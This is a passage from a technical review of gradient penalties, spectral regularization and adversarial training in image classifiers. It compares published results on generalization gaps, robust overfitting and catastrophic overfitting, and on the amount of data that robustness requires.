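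Augmentation lowered training accuracy to almost the same level as the penalty did, but test accuracy was 11 points higher with augmentation. Preventing a network from fitting its training set is therefore not enough, because what it learns instead also matters. Augmentation teaches the network which changes leave the category the same, whereas a gradient penalty reduces sensitivity to small changes whether or not they affect the category. Once the network had augmentation, the penalty added less than one point of test accuracy.

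### Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, wanted networks that would be insensitive to changes in test pictures, which are not available during training. They therefore penalised the weights. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the spectral norm σ(W) is the greatest factor by which this can stretch a vector. ReLU units never stretch anything, so the whole network can stretch a change of input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. The training loss becomes

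L + (λ/2)(σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)² + …)

with one term for each layer. In a network of ten layers with spectral norms of 2, the product is 1,024. Reducing each norm to 1.5 lowers it to about 58, and this limit applies at every possible input.

Weight decay also lowers the limit, but it shrinks the weight matrix in every direction, while the spectral penalty acts only on the direction that each layer stretches most. Yoshida and Miyato argue that this selectivity leaves the network freer to fit its training data.

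They tested both methods, ordinary training and adversarial training with one gradient step on three types of image network. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training pictures. They trained with batches of 64 and 4,096 pictures, because networks trained on large batches tend to do worse on new data. Each cell of the table gives test accuracy in per cent, followed by the generalization gap in percentage points.

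| Network, data and batch size | Ordinary | Weight decay | Adversarial | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10, 64 | 89.8, 7.9 | 89.7, 7.4 | 88.4, 10.9 | 90.4, 6.8 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 85.8, 9.2 | 86.3, 6.4 | 87.0, 6.4 | 88.5, 4.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100, 64 | 62.6, 23.1 | 67.2, 12.0 | 62.7, 25.3 | 66.9, 9.0 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100, 4,096 | 59.7, 20.5 | 61.8, 11.9 | 60.7, 19.6 | 64.0, 9.0 |
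| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, 64 | 67.5, 31.7 | 71.8, 8.0 | 67.5, 29.9 | 70.9, 9.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, 4,096 | 63.9, 23.5 | 67.1, 11.1 | 64.9, 11.0 | 69.7, 5.1 |
| DenseNet, STL-10, 64 | 72.4, 6.3 | 72.3, 7.3 | 70.7, 6.9 | 73.5, 6.8 |
| DenseNet, STL-10, 4,096 | 68.6, 9.6 | 68.9, 5.7 | 67.6, 1.5 | 69.7, 4.2 |

The spectral penalty gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training in all eight comparisons, and it had the highest accuracy of the four methods in six of them. In the other two, weight decay did slightly better, for both networks trained on CIFAR-100 with small batches. The spectral penalty's advantage was clearest with large batches. For VGGNet with small batches, it was 0.6 percentage points, or 60 of the 10,000 test images. Yoshida and Miyato give no margins of error.

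The paper describes the spectral penalty as having the smallest gap everywhere except on STL-10, but weight decay had a smaller gap for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches. The STL-10 results show that the gap is a poor guide to accuracy. With large batches, adversarial training had by far the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. With small batches, ordinary training had the smallest gap, but the spectral penalty gave better test accuracy.

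The gaps Yoshida and Miyato report can be smaller than those at the end of training. They record the smallest difference between training and test accuracy at any time after test accuracy passes a threshold, which can be well before training ends. They say that every network eventually exceeded 95% training accuracy. If the test accuracy in the table is also the final one, the final gap for NIN with small batches was at least 28 points with the spectral penalty, whereas the table gives 9. Without any penalty, the final gap was at most about 37 points. The penalty had therefore narrowed the gap by at most about 9 points by the end of training, compared with 14 in the table.

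### Gradients at training points and test points

Yoshida and Miyato also tracked the size of the loss gradients during training. As the generalization gap grew for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the average gradient size fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Test gradients also rose and fell with the gap in their other settings, but training gradients were a poor guide to it for VGGNet and NIN.

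Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later saw the same divergence, and growing logits could explain much of it here too. The correlation also comes from following networks over the course of training, when many quantities rise, so two of them rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

Sokolić and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps can have larger gradients at test points. They trained fully connected networks of different depths on 5,000 MNIST digits, with no gradient penalty. Almost all of these networks classified every training digit correctly, so higher test accuracy meant a smaller gap. Deeper networks had smaller gaps, and their largest Jacobian norm was smaller on the training digits but larger on the test digits. Sokolić and colleagues measured the largest norm at any single image, while Yoshida and Miyato measured an average, so the two results can both be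 right. But together they show that a smaller gap does not always go with smaller gradients at test points.

Yoshida and Miyato's experiments also show that making a network less sensitive to its input does not always make it less sensitive to changes in its weights. In DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the networks trained with the spectral penalty had the sharpest loss with respect to the weights, even though they did much better on new images than networks trained without a penalty. They suggest this is because a fixed change to the weights makes more difference when the weights are small.

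It is less certain that the spectral penalty worked by making the function flatter. DenseNets normally contain batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. Shrinking the weights before this rescaling hardly changes the function, but it changes how much each training step changes the function. The penalty may therefore have helped partly by changing how training proceeded, as weight decay can.

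### Training on few examples

Penalties should help most when data are scarce, because a function can bend more between training examples when there are fewer of them. Sokolić and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for their smallest and largest training sets, without and then with a Jacobian penalty. LaRED is a dataset of hand gesture images.

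| Data and comparison method | Smallest set | Accuracy | Largest set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weight decay | 1,000 | 94.00, 96.03 | 50,000 | 99.10, 99.35 |
| LaRED, weight decay | 2,000 | 61.40, 63.56 | 50,000 | 97.18, 97.54 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalization | 2,500 | 60.86, 66.15 | 50,000 | 87.44, 88.95 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 2,500 | 55.69, 62.79 | 50,000, augmented | 93.34, 94.32 |

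The penalty raised accuracy on new images in every comparison, by up to seven points on the small sets. This is the best evidence that a gradient penalty can reduce overfitting in practice, because lower training accuracy cannot explain these gains. The residual networks again used the layer-by-layer approximation. Varga and colleagues also report that gradient penalties improved accuracy most on small training sets. A penalty on the loss gradient did best on MNIST, and a penalty on random combinations of the logits did best on a reduced CIFAR-10.

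Hoffman and colleagues found much smaller benefits. When they trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, their penalty reduced the average norm of the logit Jacobian at test digits from 32.9 to 1.1, but accuracy rose only from 98.9% to 99.0%. With ten training digits per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, about the same as the 84.3% from weight decay. Combining the penalty with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 86.3%.

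The CIFAR-10 results are more striking. The first two numeric columns give test accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the Jacobian norm at test images for networks trained on the full training set.

| Method | 30 pictures per class | All 50,000 pictures | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 26.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 31.4 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 30.0 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
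| All three | 33.4 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

On the full training set, dropout gave both the highest accuracy and the largest gradients. The Jacobian penalty made the gradients almost 30 times smaller and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, which is more than the margins of error. So in this network, smaller gradients could accompany worse performance on new data. With 30 pictures per class, the Jacobian penalty helped, but dropout helped more.

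Sokolić and colleagues gained 1.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 set, whereas Hoffman and colleagues lost 1.4. One likely reason is that Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty strength they had chosen for MNIST without tuning it for CIFAR-10, and a weaker penalty might have done better. The two groups also used different networks and penalised the Jacobian of different outputs, which for Sokolić and colleagues were the probabilities. In both sets of results, any benefit shrinks as the training set grows.

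Hoffman and colleagues give no training accuracies, so their results do not show what happened to the generalization gap. None of the experiments in these tables added wrong labels. The experiments show that penalties can improve predictions when a network is trained on a small sample with mostly correct labels, but not whether penalties stop a network from memorising wrong ones.

### When gradients shrink only at the training points

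A penalty acts only on the gradients at the training images, so a function can satisfy it without becoming smoother elsewhere. Suppose two training points are 1 apart, with correct outputs of 0 and 1. A straight line between them has slope 1 everywhere. The curve 3t² − 2t³, where t is the distance from the first point, gives the same two outputs but has zero slope at both points, so its penalty is zero. Halfway between them, its slope is 1.5. Any smooth curve that is flat at both points must have a slope greater than 1 somewhere between them, because its average slope is still 1.

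Varga and colleagues call this a fundamental objection to gradient penalties, but answer that SGD doesn't find such solutions in practice, and support this with experiments on real and synthetic tasks. Hoffman and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they penalised the Jacobian at training images and then measured it at test images, where it fell by a similar order of magnitude on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

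Some of that fall could come from smaller logits, which reduce the Jacobian without moving the decision boundary. But Hoffman and colleagues also used an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified input. They report that a stronger penalty could typically double the distance an attacker had to move a picture to get it misclassified, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The boundary had therefore moved away from the test pictures, which rescaling the logits cannot do.

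A penalty on the loss carries a greater risk of shrinking gradients only at the training points, because the network can satisfy it just by becoming confident there. Yoshida and Miyato's curves show that ordinary training, without any penalty, produces small loss gradients at training points and large ones at test points. Finding out whether a penalty has made the function smoother therefore requires measuring slopes or attacking the network on images outside the training set.

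### Robustness and clean accuracy

Most later work on gradient penalties aimed at robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained convolutional networks with double backpropagation on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and pictures of letters in many typefaces. The penalised networks withstood adversarial examples made against other networks better than undefended networks did. At large perturbations, they also generally did better than adversarially trained networks. They remained vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and those attacks also worked against all the other networks.

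Accuracy on unaltered pictures was usually about the same with and without the penalty, partly because of how Ross and Doshi-Velez chose its strength. They tried a range of strengths and, among those that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy on validation pictures, picked the one with the best accuracy under transferred attacks. Networks with stronger penalties took longer to reach high accuracy, and the strongest penalties made them worse. The results show that the penalty could add some robustness on these simple tasks with little loss of accuracy, but they do not show any improvement on unaltered pictures. Ross and Doshi-Velez do not report the generalization gap.

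Eleven people also judged altered MNIST digits. They saw the attacker's target digit in 16.4% of the images that fooled a penalised network, compared with 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary network. To fool the penalised network, then, an attacker sometimes had to make one digit look like another to people. The study was small, but the result suggests that the penalty changed which patterns the network responded to as well as how strongly it responded.

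The loss in accuracy is clearer on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient, the relevant norm for attacks with a per-pixel limit. They tested the network with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein designed to work even when gradients vanish, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4/255.

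| Training method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained without adversarial examples, but it achieved more than 90% of the robustness that adversarial training gave, with about 60% of the computation. This is strong evidence that large gradients at ordinary pictures are a major cause of vulnerability. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 6.4 points. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack by almost one point and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5.

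This trade-off would be expected if part of the gradient came from non-robust features that help on new data. But a strong penalty could also lower accuracy by making the training data harder to fit. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report training accuracy, so one cannot tell from their figures which explanation holds or whether the gap between training and test accuracy changed.

### Penalties that fail to train

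A null result may mean that small gradients bring no benefit, or that training never properly achieved them. The second is a particular concern for ReLU networks because their logits are piecewise linear in the input, so the slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Varga and colleagues point out that a penalty on the logit Jacobian is therefore discontinuous in the weights and provides no training signal for the biases, though they saw no difficulties from this in their experiments.

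Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had difficulty when they applied a strong gradient penalty to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With ReLU units, clean accuracy was only 16.94% and accuracy under attack was 6.82%. Replacing the ReLUs with GeLUs, a smooth alternative, raised these to 60.34% and 30.00%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either type of unit, so the ReLU network was capable of greater robustness. The use of ReLUs could explain why earlier penalties gave disappointing robustness on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that the choice of optimizer and a low initial learning rate were also important.

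The same group obtained some robustness without penalising gradient size. They trained the Swin Transformer so that its gradients lined up with the edges in each picture. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35.02%, while clean accuracy fell to 76.80%. The direction of the gradient therefore affects robustness too, although changing its direction could also have changed its size.

*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) compares an input-gradient penalty with DREG, a new penalty on the derivatives inside each layer, using small MNIST networks and three random seeds. In the smallest network with polynomial units, test accuracy was 95.94% and the average input gradient was 0.224, both with and without the input-gradient penalty. The penalty was probably too weak. Because it did not shrink the gradient, this test cannot show whether smaller gradients would have helped.

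DREG made the gradients smaller, with little effect on accuracy. In the same network, the average gradient halved to 0.109 and accuracy rose to 96.38%, a rise within the variation between seeds. In a ReLU network of the same size, the average gradient fell by 28% and accuracy fell from 96.33% to 96.05%. The networks are small and the task is easy, but the results agree with Hoffman and colleagues' finding that gradients can be much smaller without changing accuracy on MNIST.

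A follow-up paper, *DREG* (2026), reports that the input-gradient penalty consistently did worse than the DREG method, and concludes that derivatives inside the network are the better target. It argues that a network's overall gradient can look normal while individual layers amplify or distort what passes through them. The comparison with DREG is informative only if the input-gradient penalty was strong enough to work. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that penalising every layer restricts a network more than necessary, and they cite earlier reports that doing so lowered accuracy on clean data.

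*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks Achieve Competitive Accuracy and Gradient Stability* (2026) extends DREG to medical records and sentence sentiment classification. The paper cites the low variation between random seeds on both tasks as support for "genuine generalization" rather than lucky starting weights. Low variation is evidence against luck, but a network could overfit by the same amount with every seed. On the medical records, validation and test accuracy differed by only one or two points. Both sets were held out from training, so this doesn't rule out a large gap between training and test accuracy. The networks also used early stopping, which limits overfitting by itself.

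## Overfitting under adversarial training

Adversarial training covers a small region around each training picture, whereas a gradient penalty acts only on the slope at the picture itself. Adversarial training is therefore a stricter test of whether flatness around the training data prevents overfitting, and the results are mostly negative. It reduces gradient size, but the networks resist attacks on their training pictures far better than attacks on new ones, and beyond a certain point further training widens the difference.

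### Training against the worst nearby picture

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as a min-max problem. For training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a network with weights θ, the aim is to find

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the loss after the most harmful change within the limit ε. No one can compute it exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent and train on the altered picture with its original label. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The resulting losses were all similar, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not find changes that raise the loss much further.

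For small ε, the straight-line approximation turns the inner maximum into

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

when the limit applies to each pixel value, or the same expression with the L2 norm when it applies to the total length of the change. Adversarial training with small changes therefore resembles a gradient penalty of strength ε. Double backpropagation differs in penalising the square of the norm.

The correspondence is exact for a linear SVM, whose loss is max(0, 1 − y·w·x), where y is −1 or 1. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst change of up to ε in each input coordinate turns this loss into max(0, 1 − y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁). Since w is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, a classifier with a larger gradient needs a larger margin to reach zero loss.

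With larger input changes, adversarial training is harder to satisfy than a gradient penalty. In the earlier two-class example, doubling the weights almost removes the loss gradient at the correctly classified point, which would satisfy a gradient penalty. But an attacker who can move that point just to the boundary still raises its loss to 0.69, however large the weights are, so the network cannot reduce this worst-case loss only by becoming more confident at the training point.

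Adversarial training also shrinks input gradients on new pictures. In *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, Li and Spratling (2022) measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test pictures at the end of training. It averaged 276 after ordinary training and 31 after adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

### Robust overfitting

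These smaller gradients did not stop networks from overfitting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training picture correctly under attack. On test pictures it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% with one. The attack could therefore change the network's answers on many new pictures, though it rarely could on the training pictures.

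Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer training makes overfitting worse. They trained a similar network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after the 100th pass and again after the 150th. Its error rate on attacked test pictures reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.

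The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives error rates in per cent on test pictures. In each pair, the first number is the rate at the point in training with the lowest error under attack, and the second is the average over the last five passes.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Error under attack | Error on clean pictures |
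|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0, 45.6 | 10.2, 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2, 51.4 | 13.9, 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9, 78.6 | 47.3, 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7, 85.5 | 37.0, 50.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, extra training slightly improved accuracy on clean images but reduced accuracy under attack, so tests on clean images alone would not reveal the harm. ImageNet is an exception, but its results are less certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting from scratch, and the final error rates fluctuated widely.

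Network size does not explain the decline. Wider networks had lower error under attack, both at their best point in training and at the end, but at every width the final error was well above the lowest. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline either, and their best results were worse.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the stopping point by accuracy on attacked versions of them. A smaller residual network then had 46.9% error on attacked test images, almost the same as the 46.7% they got by choosing the stopping point on the test set itself.

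This changed the assessment of more complicated methods such as TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty on the difference between a network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures. Its published error rate of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which had looked like an advance, depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same attack.

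They also tried common remedies for ordinary overfitting on the smaller network. Cutout hides a random patch of each picture, and mixup trains on blends of two pictures. The last row shows the results of adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures, which an ordinary classifier labelled.

| Remedy | Lowest error under attack (%) | Error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
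| Weight decay | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra pictures | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Only the extra pictures clearly improved on the best result from early stopping. Their final error was higher mainly because the error rate fluctuated from one pass to the next, not because it rose steadily. The other methods either left much of the overfitting in place or were so strong that the network fitted its training data poorly.

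Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, later found the same dilemma with ordinary weight decay. They reduced it by adjusting the strength of the decay at every step to keep it proportional to ‖∇_w L‖/‖w‖, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights divided by the size of the weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.2% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. Both networks in the comparison used early stopping and well-tuned decay.

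### Tracing robust overfitting to the clean loss

Li and Spratling looked for the cause in the shape of the loss around each picture. They extend the straight-line approximation by one term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)δᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)δᵢδⱼ

The right side contains the clean loss and the extra loss from the attack, which depends on the slope and the curvature. Adversarial training therefore combines ordinary training with pressure to keep the slope and curvature small. Li and Spratling argue that the ordinary part causes the overfitting.

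They started from a similarity between networks trained with and without attacks. In both, an attack added more loss on test pictures than on training pictures, and this gap widened as training went on. After the first cut in the learning rate, gradients on the two sets also diverged, as Yoshida and Miyato had seen in ordinary training.

They then changed the training loss in two ways. In adversarial training with a single gradient step, they subtracted part of the clean loss, minimising L(x + δ) − αL(x) with α from 0 to 1. Larger values of α gave a smaller gap between the losses on attacked training and test pictures. In ordinary training, they added the penalty β‖∇ₓL‖², and the gap shrank as β increased.

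The interventions show that the clean loss and the gradients affect the gap, but a smaller gap need not mean better results on new pictures. When α is 1, a network that ignores its input has a loss of zero and no gap. The comparison with ordinary training is also imperfect. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under attack on either set, so it can hardly fall, and the growing gap in their losses could partly reflect larger logits. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they cannot explain why minimising the clean loss affects the gap.

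They also compared the extra loss caused by the attacks used in training with that caused by a stronger, 50-step attack. The ratio fell during training as the loss surface became more curved, because curvature makes gradient steps less reliable. To test whether weaker attacks also increase curvature, they shrank the changes to the training images, or reversed the sign of some of those changes, and trained for one more pass. The weaker the attacks, the more curved the surface became. Curvature and weak attacks can therefore reinforce each other, so the pressure to keep gradients small fades as training continues.

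The most useful test is whether smoothing the loss improves accuracy on attacked test pictures. The table shows results for a residual network that Li and Spratling trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack and tested with AutoAttack. CURE penalises curvature, measured by the difference between the gradient at a picture and at a nearby point. Li and Spratling's own method, AdvLC, penalises the largest differences between the logits for clean and attacked pictures. Weight averaging combines the network's weights from many points in training.

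| Added to adversarial training | Best accuracy under attack (%) | Final accuracy under attack (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) | Final gradient norm on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.5 | 40.4 | 83.6 | 30.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.5 | 41.9 | 83.5 | 21.2 |
| CURE | 46.2 | 42.4 | 82.7 | 17.9 |
| AdvLC | 48.7 | 45.1 | 82.2 | 18.0 |
| AdvLC and weight averaging | 50.6 | 49.7 | 82.1 | 13.9 |

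The gradient penalty made test gradients almost a third smaller, but it raised final accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points and did not improve the best accuracy. CURE and AdvLC produced gradients of nearly the same size, yet AdvLC's final accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Smoothing the loss can reduce robust overfitting, but gradient size alone does not determine how much accuracy remains.

### When single-step training fails suddenly

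Curvature also plays a part in catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when a network trains on attacks that take only one gradient step. Within a few passes through the data, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, while its accuracy against the single-step attack rises towards 100%.

Suppose the loss rises as an image moves along the attack direction, peaks halfway to the perturbation limit, and returns to its starting value at the limit. A single step straight to the limit finds no increase in loss, but an attack that takes smaller steps can stop near the peak. The network has learned to resist the single-step attack, but adversarial examples still exist within the limit.

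Rice and colleagues point out that catastrophic overfitting is not overfitting in the standard sense, because a stronger attack exposes the failure even on the training pictures. Robust overfitting does not show up on the training pictures, where accuracy under attack keeps improving. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided this, but error under attack on the test pictures still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

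*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also distinguishes the gradual decline from the abrupt one. According to the paper, researchers have mostly studied these two problems and ordinary overfitting separately. It proposes a single framework for reducing all three.

### How flat points can make a function steeper

Theory offers one reason why making a function flat at its training points might do harm. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied kernel regression, which very wide neural networks approximately follow. In the limit of small attacks and little or no regularization to keep the fitted function simple, adversarial training leads to a function that fits every training label and has zero slope at every training point.

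Such a function has to be steeper between the points, like the curve 3t² − 2t³ in the discussion of gradient penalties. Zhang and Li prove that, in several settings, adversarial training without regularization gives a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on new data than ordinary kernel regression. With a suitable amount of regularization, both are smaller than with ordinary regression.

This agrees with the success of early stopping, which acts as regularization. However, the analysis assumes that the attack size tends to zero, and real image networks only loosely resemble kernel regression. The result shows that flatness at the training points can cause steepness elsewhere, but not that this is the main cause of robust overfitting.

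### Memorising random labels under attack

A network can be stable around its training pictures and still memorise random labels for them. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels and attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Standard adversarial training failed to fit the labels, but TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training pictures.

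For nearly every picture, the network trained with TRADES therefore gave the same meaningless answer throughout the region the attack could search. Gamba and colleagues had already found wide networks that were stable around memorised labels, but they tested stability with random alterations. The TRADES result shows that predictions based on memorised noise can also withstand attacks.

Standard adversarial training failed to fit the random labels because of how it trains the network, not because the network lacked capacity. TRADES includes the clean loss, and in its first 25 passes the network began to fit the clean pictures before it could resist any attacks. Standard adversarial training uses only attacked pictures, and Dong and colleagues found that its weight updates were much less consistent. When they began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the attacked loss, the network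 fitted the random labels too. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout had little effect on how well TRADES memorised the random labels.

When some labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, until standard adversarial training could no longer fit the data. Consistent with this, Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network probably fitted most of its randomised labels. Networks can still memorise noise under adversarial training, though the training can make this harder.

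Dong and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting on correctly labelled data to memorisation. Some pictures naturally lie near the boundary between two classes, and an attack can move them even closer. The training label still assigns full probability to the original class, so it acts like noise for these altered pictures. As evidence, they report that discouraging overconfident predictions removed most of the robust overfitting across several datasets and architectures.

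### Recent work on the causes

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 gets worse as the limit on the training attack's changes rises, and is much milder at 2/255 than at 8/255. This fits the idea that attacked pictures carry unsuitable labels, since larger changes bring more pictures near a boundary. It also fits Li and Spratling's account, since curvature matters more over longer distances. The paper's own proposed explanation involves the features that networks learn for each class.

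*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on transferring robustness from large networks to small ones, names sharply varying loss and the memorisation of non-robust examples as key factors in overfitting. It describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies. More and colleagues review other explanations, which concern the stability of training and the complexity of the representations a network needs to resist attacks.

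### Why resisting attacks takes more data

The gap under attack may also be large because the training sets are too small. Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning to resist attacks can require many more examples than ordinary classification. In their main model, the two classes are Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and each coordinate has standard deviation σ.

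Suppose there are 160,000 measurements, each averaging 1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 8. A linear classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. For a new example of the positive class, its output averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 26,000, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

An attacker who changes every measurement by 0.5, which is small compared with the noise, can lower the output by 0.5 times the L1 norm of the weights. Most of each weight is noise from the single training example, so this norm is about 1.03 million and the attack lowers the output by about 515,000. The classifier then misclassifies nearly every new example. If the classifier averages 100 training examples, most of the noise cancels. The L1 norm falls to about 173,000, and the attack lowers the output by only 86,000, which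 is not enough to change its sign.

In this model, the large gradient does come from peculiarities of the training sample. Ordinary test accuracy hardly reveals this, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new example and mostly cancels in the sum. An attack instead makes the noise in every weight add up. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with σ proportional to d^(1/4), averaging about ε²√d examples is enough for robustness, up to a constant factor. No learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of order log d, whereas ordinary classification needs only one example.

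The need for extra examples depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues show that in a data model where each measurement has only two possible values, rounding each attacked value to the nearer one removes this need. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may explain why networks resist attacks so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Extra data can help even without labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide error under attack into a part that depends on accuracy and a part that depends on whether small changes to a picture alter the network's classification. The second part can be measured without labels. They report that training on unlabelled pictures improved accuracy under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues' gain from 500,000 extra pictures is further evidence that a shortage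 of data contributes to the problem.

### Clean accuracy and the size of the training set

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on clean images, depending on the number of training examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training sets grew, ordinary training came to give higher clean accuracy.

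On all of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with adversarial training at a limit of 2/255, and 79.6% at a limit of 8/255. On all of MNIST, mild adversarial training made almost no difference (99.4% against 99.3%), but the strongest setting lowered accuracy to 97.4%.

Their analysis of linear classifiers suggests why the effect reverses. Adversarial training roughly discards any measurement whose average correlation with the label is smaller than the attacker's limit. In a small sample, many weak correlations arise by chance. An unrelated measurement with a standard deviation of 1 typically shows a correlation of about 0.1 in 100 examples, but only 0.004 in 60,000. Discarding weak correlations therefore removes much of the noise from a small sample, but mostly removes real information from a large one.

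Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss can remain even with unlimited data. In their example, one feature gives the right class 95% of the time and is hard to alter. Many other features are each weakly related to the class but together allow more than 99% accuracy. An attacker can reverse the weak features' relation to the class with tiny changes, so any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the hard-to-alter feature and has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. The four points of clean accuracy it loses came from useful non-robust features, not from overfitting.

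More training data can widen the difference in clean error between adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for two simple models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* and work out when further data start to narrow the difference. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies the robust classifier's clean accuracy directly and finds that more data can improve or reduce it.

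Adversarial training can reduce robustness when training data are scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes attacks that cover a 2-by-2-pixel patch of CIFAR-10 images. Under these attacks, adversarially trained networks made more errors than ordinary ones when the training set was small, but fewer when it was large.
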